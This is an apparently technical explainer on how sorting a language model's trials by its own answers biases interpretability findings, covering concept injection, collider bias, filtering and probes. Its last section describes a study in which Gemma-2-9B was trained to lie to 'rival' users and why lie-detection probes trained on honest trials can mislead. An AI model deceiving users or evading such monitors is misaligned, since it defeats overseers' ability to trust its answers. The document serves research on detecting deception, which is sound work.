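# Sorting trials by a language model's own output: how it biases the search for internal mechanisms, and which study designs avoid it

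## What a mechanism-finding study compares

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the numbers inside a neural network to try to explain how it produces its behaviour. In many studies, a researcher runs a language model many times, records its internal state on each run and divides the runs into two groups. The researcher then compares the internal states of the two groups and treats whatever differs as the candidate mechanism.

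The result depends a good deal on how the researcher forms the groups. Researchers often sort by output, comparing runs where the model refused a request with runs where it complied, or runs where it reported something with runs where it did not. Sorting by output is convenient, but it invites selection bias, an error that arises when the researcher chooses trials by something related to the quantity under study. Features that help to form the answer tend to stand out in such a comparison, even though they may have had little part in causing it. Understanding how this bias arises requires a rough picture of the inside of a model, a few tools, and an experiment in which the researcher knows the true cause.

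### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, has 62 layers. At every token position, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Activations change with the input, whereas the model's weights stay fixed once training ends.

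A layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. Both add their results to a running vector called the residual stream. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) describes this stream as the sum of the original input and the outputs of all previous layers, a passive channel through which the components pass information along. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. If "Yes" scores far above "No", the model will nearly always answer yes.

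Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for a direction that represents a concept, where a direction is a weighted combination of many neurons. They also have to choose which layer and token position to examine. Layer 10 can depend on layer 40 only through tokens that the model has already emitted and reads back.

### The tools

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read a property, such as whether a sentence is true, from a model's activations. High accuracy means that the activations carry information about the property, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses about causes.

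A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In the basic form that Mueller and colleagues give,

f = ReLU(Wₑ(h − b_d) + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

where the W's are learned weights, the b's are learned offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. Each entry of f is the activation of one feature, and training keeps most entries at zero on any given input. The reconstruction ĥ approximates h without matching it exactly.

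A transcoder has a similar structure, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* why this is needed. A feature typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing one feature through the MLP itself soon becomes unmanageable. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLPs with a version of the transcoder, so they could draw the computation on a given prompt as a graph.

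A steering vector is a direction researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. One common way to compute it is to average the activations on each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other.

Activation patching replaces part of one run's activations with those of another run and measures how the output changes. In the example that Sharkey and colleagues use, the researcher takes activations from a prompt about the capital of Italy and places them in a run on the same prompt about France. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the patched component carries information about the country. The test gives no information about what the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Mueller and colleagues write the measured quantity as an indirect effect,

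IE = m(V = v | x) − m(do(V = v′) | x)

where m is some measure of the output, x is the input, v is the value that component V takes naturally, and "do" marks a value v′ that the experimenter has imposed.

### Concept injection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) describes an experiment called concept injection, in which the researcher adds a vector for a concept to a model's activations and asks the model whether it notices an injected thought. Lindsey built the experiment to test introspection, but it suits questions of method equally well, because the researcher knows the internal cause and can check a proposed mechanism against it.

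To create a vector for the concept "bread", the researcher prompts the model with "Tell me about bread", records the residual stream at the last token before the reply, and subtracts the average of recordings made the same way for other words. In a new conversation that doesn't mention bread, the researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so on half the trials, then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" While the model processes the question and writes its reply, the researcher adds the bread vector to the residual stream, about two-thirds of the way through the layers in Lindsey's experiments.

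The strength of the push is a choice. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, who work mostly on Gemma-3-27B, multiply the vector by 4 and add it at layer 37. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, inject at the same layer of the same model but scale the vector to the activation that it joins:

h ← h + α‖h‖v̂

Here v̂ is the concept direction scaled to length one, ‖h‖ is the length of the activation at that token, and α is 0.2, so the added vector is a fifth as long as the activation. This scaling makes layers comparable, since raw concept vectors in this model grow about twentyfold between layers 21 and 41. When α is 0.1, the model fails to report most injections, and when α is 0.4 or higher, its replies can stop following the required format.

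Macar and colleagues use a second language model to classify each reply by whether the tested model claims to detect an injected thought. The detection rate, P(detect | injection), is the share of injected trials on which the tested model makes this claim. The false positive rate, P(detect | no injection), is the same share among trials with no injection.

A detection rate can't be interpreted without the false positive rate. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that a model that reports a change on every trial has a perfect hit rate but discriminates nothing. The base version of Gemma-3-27B, before the training that turns it into a chat assistant, also fails to discriminate, claiming an injected thought on roughly 40% of injected trials and 42.3% of the others. For the finished assistant, by contrast, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues measured a detection rate of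 44.7%, with three false alarms in 972 trials. Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.1 both reported and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, with no false positives in 100 trials.

The vector might merely push the model towards "yes". Both studies tested for this by injecting concepts during unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, and neither found an increase in "yes" answers. But Macar and colleagues cite an experiment by Victor Godet on another model, Mistral-22B, in which steering shifted the logits towards "yes" about as much on control questions as on the question about injection.

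The yes-or-no answer is more interesting than the naming of the concept. Adding a bread vector late in the network is enough to make the word "bread" more likely. But the vector has no obvious link to the idea of having received an injection, so a correct "yes" requires some further computation.

### From the vector to the answer

That computation forms a causal chain, which in idealised form runs:

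injected vector → internal evidence of a disturbance → decision → wording of the answer → output

The vector alters the residual stream. Components in later layers respond to the change, and their activity is the internal evidence. Other components combine this evidence and determine whether the answer will be yes or no. Still others turn that decision into words, by raising the logit of "Yes" or preparing a phrase such as "I detect". The output is the token the model emits. A real network may be less orderly, with the decision spread over many layers or part of the vector acting directly on the wording.

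Still, one link can hold without the next, which is a reason to name them separately. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into the 64-layer model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during an earlier turn of a conversation, then removed the vector before asking about it. They read the intermediate layers with the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final conversion step to an unfinished residual stream. A signal for "yes" emerged at about layer 48, peaked around layers 58 to 62 and dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. With a plain prompt, the model still answered no, giving "yes" a final probability of 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one.

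Ferrara reports a wider gap in eight open-weight models of up to 15 billion parameters. The models' answers separated altered runs from unaltered ones with an AUROC of about 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. (AUROC is the probability that a random altered run scores higher than a random unaltered one.) Yet in the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated the intervention's strength, a linear probe detected the intervention with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. These models are smaller than Gemma-3-27B and Ferrara used several kinds of intervention, so the result does not contradict the detection rates above. But it does mean that a model's "no" is poor evidence that its internal state was unaltered.

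An upstream cause is an internal state that arises before the model has settled on an answer and helps determine it, such as the evidence of a disturbance in the bread experiment. A response feature is an internal feature that helps word or emit an answer already largely decided, such as a late feature that raises the logit of "Yes". Intervening on either can change the model's output, so the two are easy to confuse.

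*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes an experiment on a different task, in which the model Qwen2.5-3B reports a colour and also applies a rule that depends on the colour. Patching one small set of directions changed the reported colour on every test item but never changed the result of the rule. Patching a second set changed the result of the rule on every item and the reported colour on 32% of them. These figures come from a single training run on 240 items, though the separation also appeared in a second model, Falcon3. A researcher who looked only at the colour reports would have found the first set of directions and might well have taken it for the value that the model uses in its reasoning.

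Whether something counts as "upstream" depends on the question. As Mueller and colleagues note, any node in a causal chain can be the effect of an earlier node and the cause of a later one. The evidence of a disturbance, for example, is upstream of the decision and downstream of the bread vector. The decision is upstream if the question is why the reply began with "Yes" and not "I do", but it comes too late to explain how the network registers a disturbance. Token position also matters, because once the model has emitted "Yes", that word is an input to everything after it. Unless they specify otherwise, Macar and colleagues measure their features at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins.

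### Where the output enters the analysis

Suppose a researcher injects the bread vector 100 times at one strength, and the model answers yes 45 times and no 55 times. Sorting by output means comparing the activations from the 45 yes trials with those from the 55 no trials. Macar and colleagues did something similar, but sorted concepts instead of trials. They split 500 concepts into 242 "success" concepts, which the model reported on at least 32% of trials, and 258 "failure" concepts, and then studied the direction that separates the two groups' average vectors. They chose the 32% threshold because it made the groups easiest to tell apart in activation space, so the measured separation must be slightly inflated. The "no" side of such a split also mixes clear denials with breakdowns, because their judge marks garbled replies as no.

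Filtering by output happens before the analysis starts and is easier to miss. The researcher keeps only trials with a certain output, such as correct answers. In the bread experiment, that would mean discarding the 55 noes and tracing the vector through the other 45 runs. Something similar is standard in circuit discovery, the search for the part of a network that performs a given task. Sharkey and colleagues say the usual first step is to pick a task that the model can perform and a dataset on which it performs it. The answers therefore determine which trials are analyzed, even if the analysis never compares one answer with another.

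Scoring by output ranks internal components by how much they move the output. A researcher could take every transcoder feature active on the bread trials and compute how far it pushes "Yes" above "No". Macar and colleagues used such a score, direct logit attribution:

score = (w · (u_Yes − u_No)) × a

where w is the direction that the feature writes into the residual stream, a is its activation, and u_Yes and u_No are the directions that the final step reads as "Yes" and "No". They kept the 200 features with the most negative scores, those that push hardest towards "No", for further tests. The score covers only the direct path from a feature to the logits. A feature that works by switching other features on or off can score near zero and matter a great deal.

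Gradient scores also include effects through indirect paths. They multiply the gradient of the output with respect to an activation by the size of a proposed change to that activation. This approximates, for all components at once, the result of patching each one. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly uses the gradient to find SAE features that the output is sensitive to, and compares them with the features that align best with a probe.

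Sorting by cause means comparing groups of trials that differ in something the researcher set, whatever the model answered. For example, the researcher might compare runs with the bread vector against runs without it, or weak injections against strong ones. The model's answer then cannot influence which group a run belongs to. The researcher usually still records the answer, but as a result of the experiment. The answer becomes a problem when the researcher uses it to help choose the trials or the components.

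One study can use both approaches, sometimes in a single step. When Macar and colleagues searched for features that carry evidence of an injection, they required a feature's activation to rise with the injection's strength, a criterion based on the cause, and to correlate with detection, a criterion based on the model's output. Anyone judging such a study has to check each selection rule separately.

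### Why researchers use outputs at all

Researchers often sort trials by the model's output because they have nothing else to sort by. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a user's request. The cause may be a representation of toxicity, a superficial correlate of toxicity such as the mention of a demographic group, or something nobody has thought of. Researchers can't vary a cause without some idea of what it is, but they can still collect refusals. The refusals are also the behaviour they want to explain, and explaining behaviour is one of the three main goals that Mueller and colleagues set out for the field.

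Researchers who know which trials had an injection can still be tempted to sort them by the model's answers. In experiments by Macar and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B reported an injection of "trees" on 97% of trials and an injection of "monuments" on none, with the same layer and strength setting. Comparing injected with uninjected runs shows what an injection changes inside the model, but without further work it doesn't explain why the model said yes to one injection and no to another. A researcher who sorts the trials by answer to explain this will find many differences. Some will belong to features that led to the yes and others to features that only helped to word it, and the comparison alone can't separate them.

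## Why sorting by output favours late features

Three variables are enough to produce the bias. Let Z be a cause, such as the size of the disturbance that an injected vector creates. Let M be the mechanism that registers the disturbance, and let R be the response, the state that settles which word the model emits. M and R each copy the variable before them and add something of their own:

M = Z + e₁

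R = M + e₂

Z, e₁ and e₂ are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. The output is "yes" whenever R is above its median, so half the trials produce a "yes". The e terms stand for everything else that differs between trials and affects the same components, such as the wording of the prompt or the choice of concept. They don't represent randomness inside the network, because a language model's pass over a given text is a fixed calculation.

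In this chain, raising Z by one unit raises R by one unit, and so does raising M by one unit. Sorting by output still produces unequal gaps. Take the average of a variable X on yes trials, subtract its average on no trials, and divide by the standard deviation of X over all trials. For normal variables the result is

gap(X) = 2√(2/π) × corr(X, R) ≈ 1.60 × corr(X, R)

Z, M and R have variances of 1, 2 and 3, and their correlations with R are 0.58, 0.82 and 1. The gaps follow from these values. The table also gives the AUROC for telling yes trials from no trials using each variable alone, and repeats the calculations for an experiment in which Z is the same on every trial.

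| Variable | Gap when Z varies | AUROC | Gap when Z is constant | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z (cause) | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.50 |
| M (mechanism) | 1.30 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 0.83 |
| R (response) | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.00 |

Many researchers divide the gap by the spread within each group instead of the overall spread. This keeps the order but increases the differences, giving gaps of 1.04, 1.72 and 2.65. Adding more steps shrinks the gaps for the early variables. In a chain of n such steps, the variable at step j has a gap of 1.60 × √(j/n) relative to the overall spread, so the first of sixty would have a gap of about 0.21. Real layers don't each add exactly one unit of noise, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on that.

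Gradient scores also favour late features. In the chain, the effect on the response per unit of change is the same for all three variables. If the proposed change is each variable's typical deviation from its average, the scores are 1 for Z, 1.41 for M and 1.73 for R, only because variation accumulates along the chain.

The right-hand half of the table describes a common experiment, in which one concept is injected at one strength into many prompts. The injection may be why the model ever answers yes, but it is the same in every trial, so it can't differ between the groups. Statisticians call this range restriction. *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (Price, 2026) gives the example of two rare diseases that occur only in white mice. A laboratory that breeds only white mice will miss the correlation between the diseases, because it has held their common cause fixed.

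Sorting by cause reverses the order. The gaps between high-Z and low-Z trials are 1.60 for Z, 1.13 for M and 0.92 for R. So sorting by cause is also biased, but towards features that merely register the input. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) acknowledges this problem in an experiment that places a known cue in the prompt. Its rule for choosing a layer cannot distinguish a layer that encodes the cue from one that uses it, and is likely to pick an early layer near the cue's tokens regardless of where the model uses the cue. In the chain, M is the only variable with a gap above 1 under both ways of sorting. That is some reason to run both comparisons, though a large gap in each still wouldn't prove that M causes the output.

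### The data-processing inequality

The ordering in the chain doesn't depend on normal distributions. It follows from a theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, under which processing a signal cannot add information about where the signal came from. The theorem applies whenever each variable in a chain affects the later ones only through the next. Write Y for the answer and I(X; Y) for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Then

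I(Z; Y) ≤ I(M; Y) ≤ I(R; Y)

In the example, the three values are about 0.17, 0.41 and 1 bit. A search for the variable that best predicts the answer will therefore rank R above Z, and collecting more trials only makes that ranking more certain.

The inequality also implies that information about the cause cannot increase along the chain. The experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fits this pattern, since the signal in the model's intermediate layers had almost vanished by the final answer.

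The theorem is easy to apply too broadly, because the late advantage holds only for single features and simple readouts. The complete state of a transformer at layer 20, taken over all token positions, determines the state at layer 40, so both hold the same amount of information about the answer. At layer 20, however, that information may be spread over many directions and token positions, while by layer 40 the network may have concentrated it in one direction that a linear probe can find.

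Single features don't always form a chain, either. Suppose Z feeds three response features in parallel, each equal to Z plus its own independent noise of variance 1, and the answer depends on their sum. The gap is now 1.38 for Z and 1.30 for each response feature, because each response feature is only one part of the sum, while Z influences all three parts. A cause that acts through many routes can therefore outrank any one of its effects.

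Measurement error can also reverse the order. Researchers observe R only through a probe or an SAE feature, and late states can be harder to read than early ones. In the original chain, if the reading of R contains independent error with a variance above 1.5, its gap drops below that of a perfectly measured M. A variance above 6 drops it below that of Z. Finding a strong early feature in an output-sorted comparison therefore doesn't show that the comparison was unbiased.

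### Two causes that meet in the answer

Unlike the chain, which has a single cause, a model's "yes" usually has several, and some of them have nothing to do with what the researcher wants to explain. Let E be evidence of a disturbance and B a readiness to say yes, which might come from the phrasing of the question. E and B are independent, and each is 1 or 0 with equal probability. The model says yes if either is 1.

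Of the four equally likely combinations, three produce a yes. E equals 1 in two of those three and never on a no trial, so the gap between the groups is 2/3. The same count gives B a gap of 2/3. B's gap is real, since readiness does produce yeses in this example. But only E has anything to do with the injection, and the contrast scores them equally. The control questions in the injection experiments deal with one version of this problem, a general pull towards "yes", but not with a readiness that arises only when the question is about injected thoughts.

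Within the yes trials, E and B are negatively correlated. The three remaining combinations of E and B are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), each with probability 1/3. The covariance is 1/3 − (2/3)² = −1/9 and each variable has variance 2/9, so the correlation is −0.5. On a yes trial, E must be 1 if B is 0, but is 1 only half the time if B is 1. A researcher who looked only at yes trials would see evidence features active less often when readiness features are active, and might well report an inhibitory connection between them, even though the example contains none.

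The output in this example is a collider, a variable with two or more causes. Elwert and Winship (2014) trace what sociologists call endogenous selection bias to conditioning on a collider, whether by controlling for it, stratifying on it or selecting cases by it. Much earlier, Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, discussed diseases that appear related among hospital patients because either can bring a person into hospital. He contrasted two procedures that yield identical-looking tables. Laboratory experimenters form the groups before the treatment has had any effect, whereas investigators using the statistical practice he criticised form them after all the effects have occurred. Sorting a model's trials by its answers follows the statistical practice, even when the rest of the experiment was done under laboratory control.

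The induced correlation need not be negative. Nguyen (2016), in *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables*, derives conditions for its sign. For two independent causes the basic case is short. Write π with two subscripts for the probability of a yes at given values of E and B. Among yes trials, the odds ratio between E and B, which equals 1 when they are unrelated, is

OR = (π₁₁ × π₀₀) / (π₁₀ × π₀₁)

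In the coin example π₀₀ is 0, so the odds ratio is 0, the most negative association possible. If the probabilities of a yes are instead 0.2 with neither cause, 0.4 with either one and 0.8 with both, the odds ratio is exactly 1 among the yes trials, which means no false association, but (0.2 × 0.8)/(0.6 × 0.6), or 0.44, among the no trials. Which group shows a false association, and in which direction, depends on how the causes combine, which is usually what the researcher is trying to find out.

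Analyses that combine several features can have the same problem without sorting any trials. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) simulate patients who eat breakfast before a diabetes test. Each gram of carbohydrate adds 0.4 to the measured glucose and diabetes adds 40, so 100 grams of carbohydrate has the same effect as the disease. Breakfast and diabetes are independent. But among patients with the same high reading, those who ate more are less likely to be diabetic, because breakfast accounts for more of the reading. A standard method for scoring feature importance therefore gives carbohydrate a negative score, as though a large breakfast protected against diabetes. Martin and Haufe note that scoring each feature on its own avoids this error, but it can miss features that matter only in combination.

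An account that predicts well can still be wrong about causes. In *When Everyone Can Build a Model*, van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska (2026) simulated a drug that lowers blood pressure and fitted regressions with different sets of variables. The set that included a collider explained the most variance in blood pressure but gave the drug's effect the wrong sign, while the set that recovered the true effect fitted less well. A researcher who chose between accounts of a model's behaviour by how well they predicted its answers could make the same mistake.

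Randomising the injection does not fix the analysis either. Schneider (2020), who collected examples of collider bias from economic history, points out that the bias usually has nothing to do with how the treatment was assigned. In the coin example, the experimenter could set E by tossing a coin and the correlation of −0.5 among yes trials would remain. It helps to set evidence and readiness separately, in a two-by-two design, and to keep every trial in its assigned group.

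### Many samples from one prompt

Suppose the 100 bread trials from the earlier example, 45 yeses and 55 noes, all use the same prompt. A researcher might look for what differed inside the network on the 45 yes trials.

The model performs the same calculation on the prompt in all 100 runs, so its activations at every layer and prompt token are identical, apart from tiny numerical differences that can arise in the hardware. Each run gives the same probabilities for the next token, perhaps 45% for "Yes" and 55% for "No", and a random number generator outside the network then picks one. The contrast between yes and no trials at the last prompt token is therefore zero for the injected vector, the evidence of a disturbance, and the features that raise the logit of "Yes".

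One token later, the model reads its own "Yes" or "No" as input, so a probe could separate the two groups perfectly by detecting that word. It would also find features that prepare a description of the thought on yes trials and others that prepare a denial on no trials. All of these features result from text already written, so they can't explain why the first word was "Yes", though they may affect the rest of the reply.

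In a longer reply, it is harder to spot where two runs diverge. A model that reasons before answering might write "something feels unusual" in one run and "nothing stands out" in another, and its verdict may follow from that phrase. Features that respond to the phrase then cause the verdict, but the difference between the runs still began with a random draw. Tracing those features back leads to the sampled phrase, not to any difference in how the network registered the injection.

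Most datasets include both different prompts and repeated samples from each. For example, one prompt might yield "yes" 60% of the time and another 40%, with equal numbers of runs. A feature that is 1 on every run of the first prompt and 0 on every run of the second would then be active on 60% of the yes trials and 40% of the no trials. That gap is only 0.2, even if the feature fully accounts for the difference in probability between the prompts. A feature that detects the emitted word "Yes" would have a gap of 1. Comparing the prompts' probabilities of "yes" instead of the sampled answers removes the random draw, but it does not change the chain or the collider.

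### Keeping only some of the answers

Filtering by output can also distort an estimate. Writing about economics, Heckman (1979) argued in *Sample selection bias as a specification error* that analysing a non-random sample amounts to leaving a variable out of the equation.

In the three-variable chain, regressing M on Z over all trials gives a slope of 1, the true effect. Over yes trials alone, the slope is about 0.73. The lower a trial's Z, the higher its noise terms must be for it to pass the filter. Among yes trials, the average noise therefore falls as Z rises, and this missing variable hides part of Z's effect. A researcher who keeps only yes trials, perhaps to see the mechanism at its clearest, will underestimate the link from cause to mechanism.

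For an average, the size of the distortion has an exact formula. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derive it for studies of whether a model's written reasoning, its chain of thought, reflects the computation behind its answer. Let A be the quantity of interest and let C be 1 if a trial passes the filter and 0 if it doesn't. The average of A over the trials that pass is E[AC]/E[C], where E[ ] denotes an average over all trials. Subtracting the average over all trials gives

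Δ = E[AC]/E[C] − E[A]

  = (E[AC] − E[A]E[C]) / E[C]

  = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds however A and C come to be related. It applies to the activation of an SAE feature as well as to a measure of reasoning. In the coin example, keeping only the yes trials raises the average of E from 1/2 to 2/3, an increase of 1/6, which matches the formula's 0.125/0.75. Dividing the covariance by P(C = 1) × P(C = 0) instead gives the difference in the average of A between trials that pass and trials that fail, so the effects of filtering and sorting both depend on the same covariance.

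Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the formula also means that filtering can shift an average by at most √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations, where p is the share of trials kept. That limit is a third of a standard deviation for a filter that keeps 90% of trials, and about 1.1 for one that keeps 45%, such as keeping only the yes trials in the bread example.

Pan and Pan measured the gap on arithmetic problems in which each step depends on earlier ones. They gave a model each original problem and recorded whether it answered correctly (C). Separately, they gave it a version with one intermediate value changed and used a program to compute the new correct answer. They set A to 1 if the model's new answer matched the program's. Because the program could compute an answer for every problem, they could measure A whether or not the model had solved the original.

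For GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company ZhipuAI, the 1,000 problems divided as follows:

| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the change | 299 | 208 |
| Did not follow it | 216 | 277 |

The model followed the change on 50.7% of all problems and on 58.1% (299 of 515) of those it had first answered correctly. Keeping only the correctly answered problems therefore raised the rate by 7.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 10.4). In three other models the increase was 6.0, 2.4 and 1.6 points, and the two smaller increases were compatible with zero. Across all four models, the pooled odds ratio between answering correctly and following the change was 1.70. GLM-5.3 contributed most of the evidence, but the pooled association remained statistically significant without it.

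Problem difficulty may explain part of the gap, since a filter for correct answers keeps easier problems and the model may also follow changes more reliably on those. Pan and Pan grouped the problems by the number of operations that they could edit. Differences between these groups accounted for 42.8% of the GLM-5.3 gap, or about 3.1 of the 7.4 points, and the source of the rest has not been identified. The 42.8% share is descriptive, has a wide interval of 26.8% to 69.1%, and depends on how the answers are grouped. Grouping the same answers by how far the edit moved the correct result gives 26.6%. Operation count is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since the model followed the change 55.3% of the time on problems with eleven editable operations, more often than on problems with three to eight.

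A collider could explain part of that remainder. If a model can reach a correct answer either by reasoning or by a shortcut, such as copying a hint, then correctness is a common effect of the two, and keeping only correct answers creates an association between them. Pan and Pan work out this case in theory, but their detector found no shortcut use in the main runs, so they did not observe the collider path. It remains possible, because 72% of the hints were correct and the detector would miss a model that silently used a correct hint. However, the simplest version of their shortcut theory predicted gaps 6 to 12 times as large as the measured ones, which is a reason not to attribute the 7.4 points to a collider.

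In a small separate test, models received an instruction to rely on a stated value that was wrong. DeepSeek-v4-pro followed the instruction on all 12 problems and got every one wrong. In one representative case, it worked out the right value but put the stated value in its final answer. A filter for correct answers would discard all 12 runs and so lose the clearest evidence of reasoning that doesn't control the answer.

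It is hard to say how common such filters are. Pan and Pan examined 18 papers on this and related kinds of evaluation and found that the rules for which cases to keep differ even within a paper. Some analyses keep only correct answers, others keep cases where two predictions agree or where a hint changed the answer, and several keep every case. Pan and Pan chose the papers to compare protocols, so their review doesn't estimate how common these filters are across the field.

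Some studies of internal mechanisms use similar rules. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) looks for the direction that represents bias in a language model that grades texts. The study pairs each text with an altered version and subtracts one set of activations from the other, which is sorting by cause. But it first drops the pairs in which the alteration didn't move the grade far enough in the expected direction. It then narrows one set of the remaining cases to those whose activations lie furthest from normal, to get a cleaner signal. The first filter is sensible because a grade that didn't move leaves no error to explain. However, the resulting direction can include whatever made those texts easy to misjudge, along with the effect of the alteration. Comparing it with the direction from all pairs would show how much the first filter matters.

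Reweighting can undo some of the distortion. The researcher estimates each kept trial's chance of passing the filter and gives more weight to trials that were unlikely to pass. Pan and Pan estimated those chances from operation count and removed 23% to 34% of the gap. Breen and Ermisch (*Using inverse probability weighting to address post-outcome collider bias*) find that the method gives the right answer only in specific situations and in others just reduces the bias. When A can be measured on every trial, dropping the filter is simpler and better.

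### When the answer is a safe guide

Late features are useful for some purposes. A monitor that predicts whether a model is about to refuse needs features that correlate with refusal, wherever they fall in the causal chain. As van Aalst and colleagues note, a prediction can legitimately rest on any association, provided new cases resemble the old ones. Late features are also useful for studying how a model words a decision it has already made.

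Filtering does not change an average when the covariance in the formula is zero, which happens if the measured quantity is unrelated to the output or if every trial passes. Pan and Pan found no gap on a set of logic problems that GLM-5.3 answered with 99.5% accuracy. So when a model almost always gets a task right, discarding its few errors is unlikely to bias the results much, though the task also gives researchers little evidence about why the model fails.

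Sorting by output and sorting by cause can also produce the same groups, if a model says yes on every injected trial and no on every other. Gemma-3-27B comes close to this only in its yes group. At the 44.7% detection rate given earlier, with almost no false alarms, an experiment with equal numbers of injected and uninjected trials would yield a yes group that is over 99% injected. About 36% of the no group would also be injected, so a no answer is poor evidence that there was no injection.

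Sorting by output is also harmless when the researcher compares only a cause that they assigned at random. Medical researchers often start from patients with and without a disease and look back at their exposures. In *Statistical Aspects of the Analysis of Data From Retrospective Studies of Disease*, Mantel and Haenszel (1959) set out methods for such studies and warned that a badly chosen comparison group can create misleading associations. Random assignment removes that worry for the assigned cause. A table of injections against answers gives the same odds ratio whether the trials are grouped by injection or by answer, because the four counts are the same. The protection doesn't extend to other features that differ between the yes and no trials, because nobody randomised those.

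*Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*, a paper on medical studies, distinguishes internal bias within the selected sample from a further discrepancy between that sample and the wider population. A researcher who asks only how the model behaves on the trials that pass the filter avoids the discrepancy, but the filter may still have created false relations among those trials. In the coin example, evidence and readiness still correlate at −0.5 among the yes trials, even if the question is only about those trials.

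An output-sorted comparison can still supply candidates for a later experiment. The list will favour late features and omit any cause that never varied, but a wrong candidate wastes only the time needed to reject it. The later experiment has to be separate. *What Would Falsify It?* warns that choosing a layer by the outcome of an intervention biases the test that follows. Running the test on fresh trials removes the part of this bias due to chance, but the researcher will still have looked only where the output moved most.

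## Training and reading probes

A probe turns a comparison between two groups of trials into a measuring instrument. The researcher labels some trials, finds the direction in the activations that separates the labels, and scores new trials by their position along it. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use one of the simplest recipes:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

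Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the two labelled groups, and μ is their midpoint. Many other studies use logistic regression, which adjusts w until the scores predict the labels as well as possible. With either method, w picks up any difference between the groups, including the late features that stand out when the labels come from the model's answers.

The model's answer can enter this procedure in several places, most obviously through the label. Some researchers label trials by something they control, such as a number in the prompt, and others by what the model said. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that a sampled answer may not be the more probable one. Labelling trials by the more probable answer gives repeated samples with identical activations the same label.

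Token position and layer matter because they determine how close the probe is to the output. At the last token of the prompt, for example, the final layer must contain the information used to predict the next word.

The choice of training contexts is easier to overlook. If two properties have the same value on every training trial, adding more trials of the same kind won't reveal which one the probe has learned.

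### The ally and the rival

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studies this problem with a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing this way until it answered falsely on every rival trial and truthfully on at least 99.8% of ally trials.

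The user also supplies a code for the answer, such as "L" for 0 and "K" for 1. With that code and a secret bit of 1, the trials look like this:

| | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Letter to emit | K | L |

To catch lies, a researcher might train a truth probe on trials where the model is honest and apply it to trials where the model may be lying. But on ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so training a truth probe and training a prescribed-answer probe are the same calculation and produce the same w. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

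The consequence on rival trials is exact. Pick a random rival trial whose bit is 1 and call its probe score s₁, then pick one whose bit is 0 and call its score s₀. As a truth probe, the ally-trained probe has

AUROC(truth) = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

On rival trials the prescribed answer is the reverse of the bit, so the positive cases for a prescribed-answer probe are the trials whose bit is 0:

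AUROC(prescribed) = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

Either s₁ is larger, s₀ is larger, or they tie. The probabilities of these three outcomes add up to 1, and so do the two AUROCs. The proof doesn't depend on the model or the layer. Jayabahu computed both AUROCs for 751 combinations of experiment and layer, and their sums equaled 1 to within rounding error, which confirms only that the code was correct.

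At the final layer of the Gemma model, the ally-trained probe had an average truth AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, over three training runs. The same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, and the ally trials give no reason to describe it as a probe for the truth rather than for the prescribed answer. The low truth AUROC therefore does not show that the model has learned to hide the truth or stopped representing it. Reversing the probe's scores would rank the rival trials almost perfectly by the true bit, so the information is still there. A probe with no information would have an AUROC of about 0.5.

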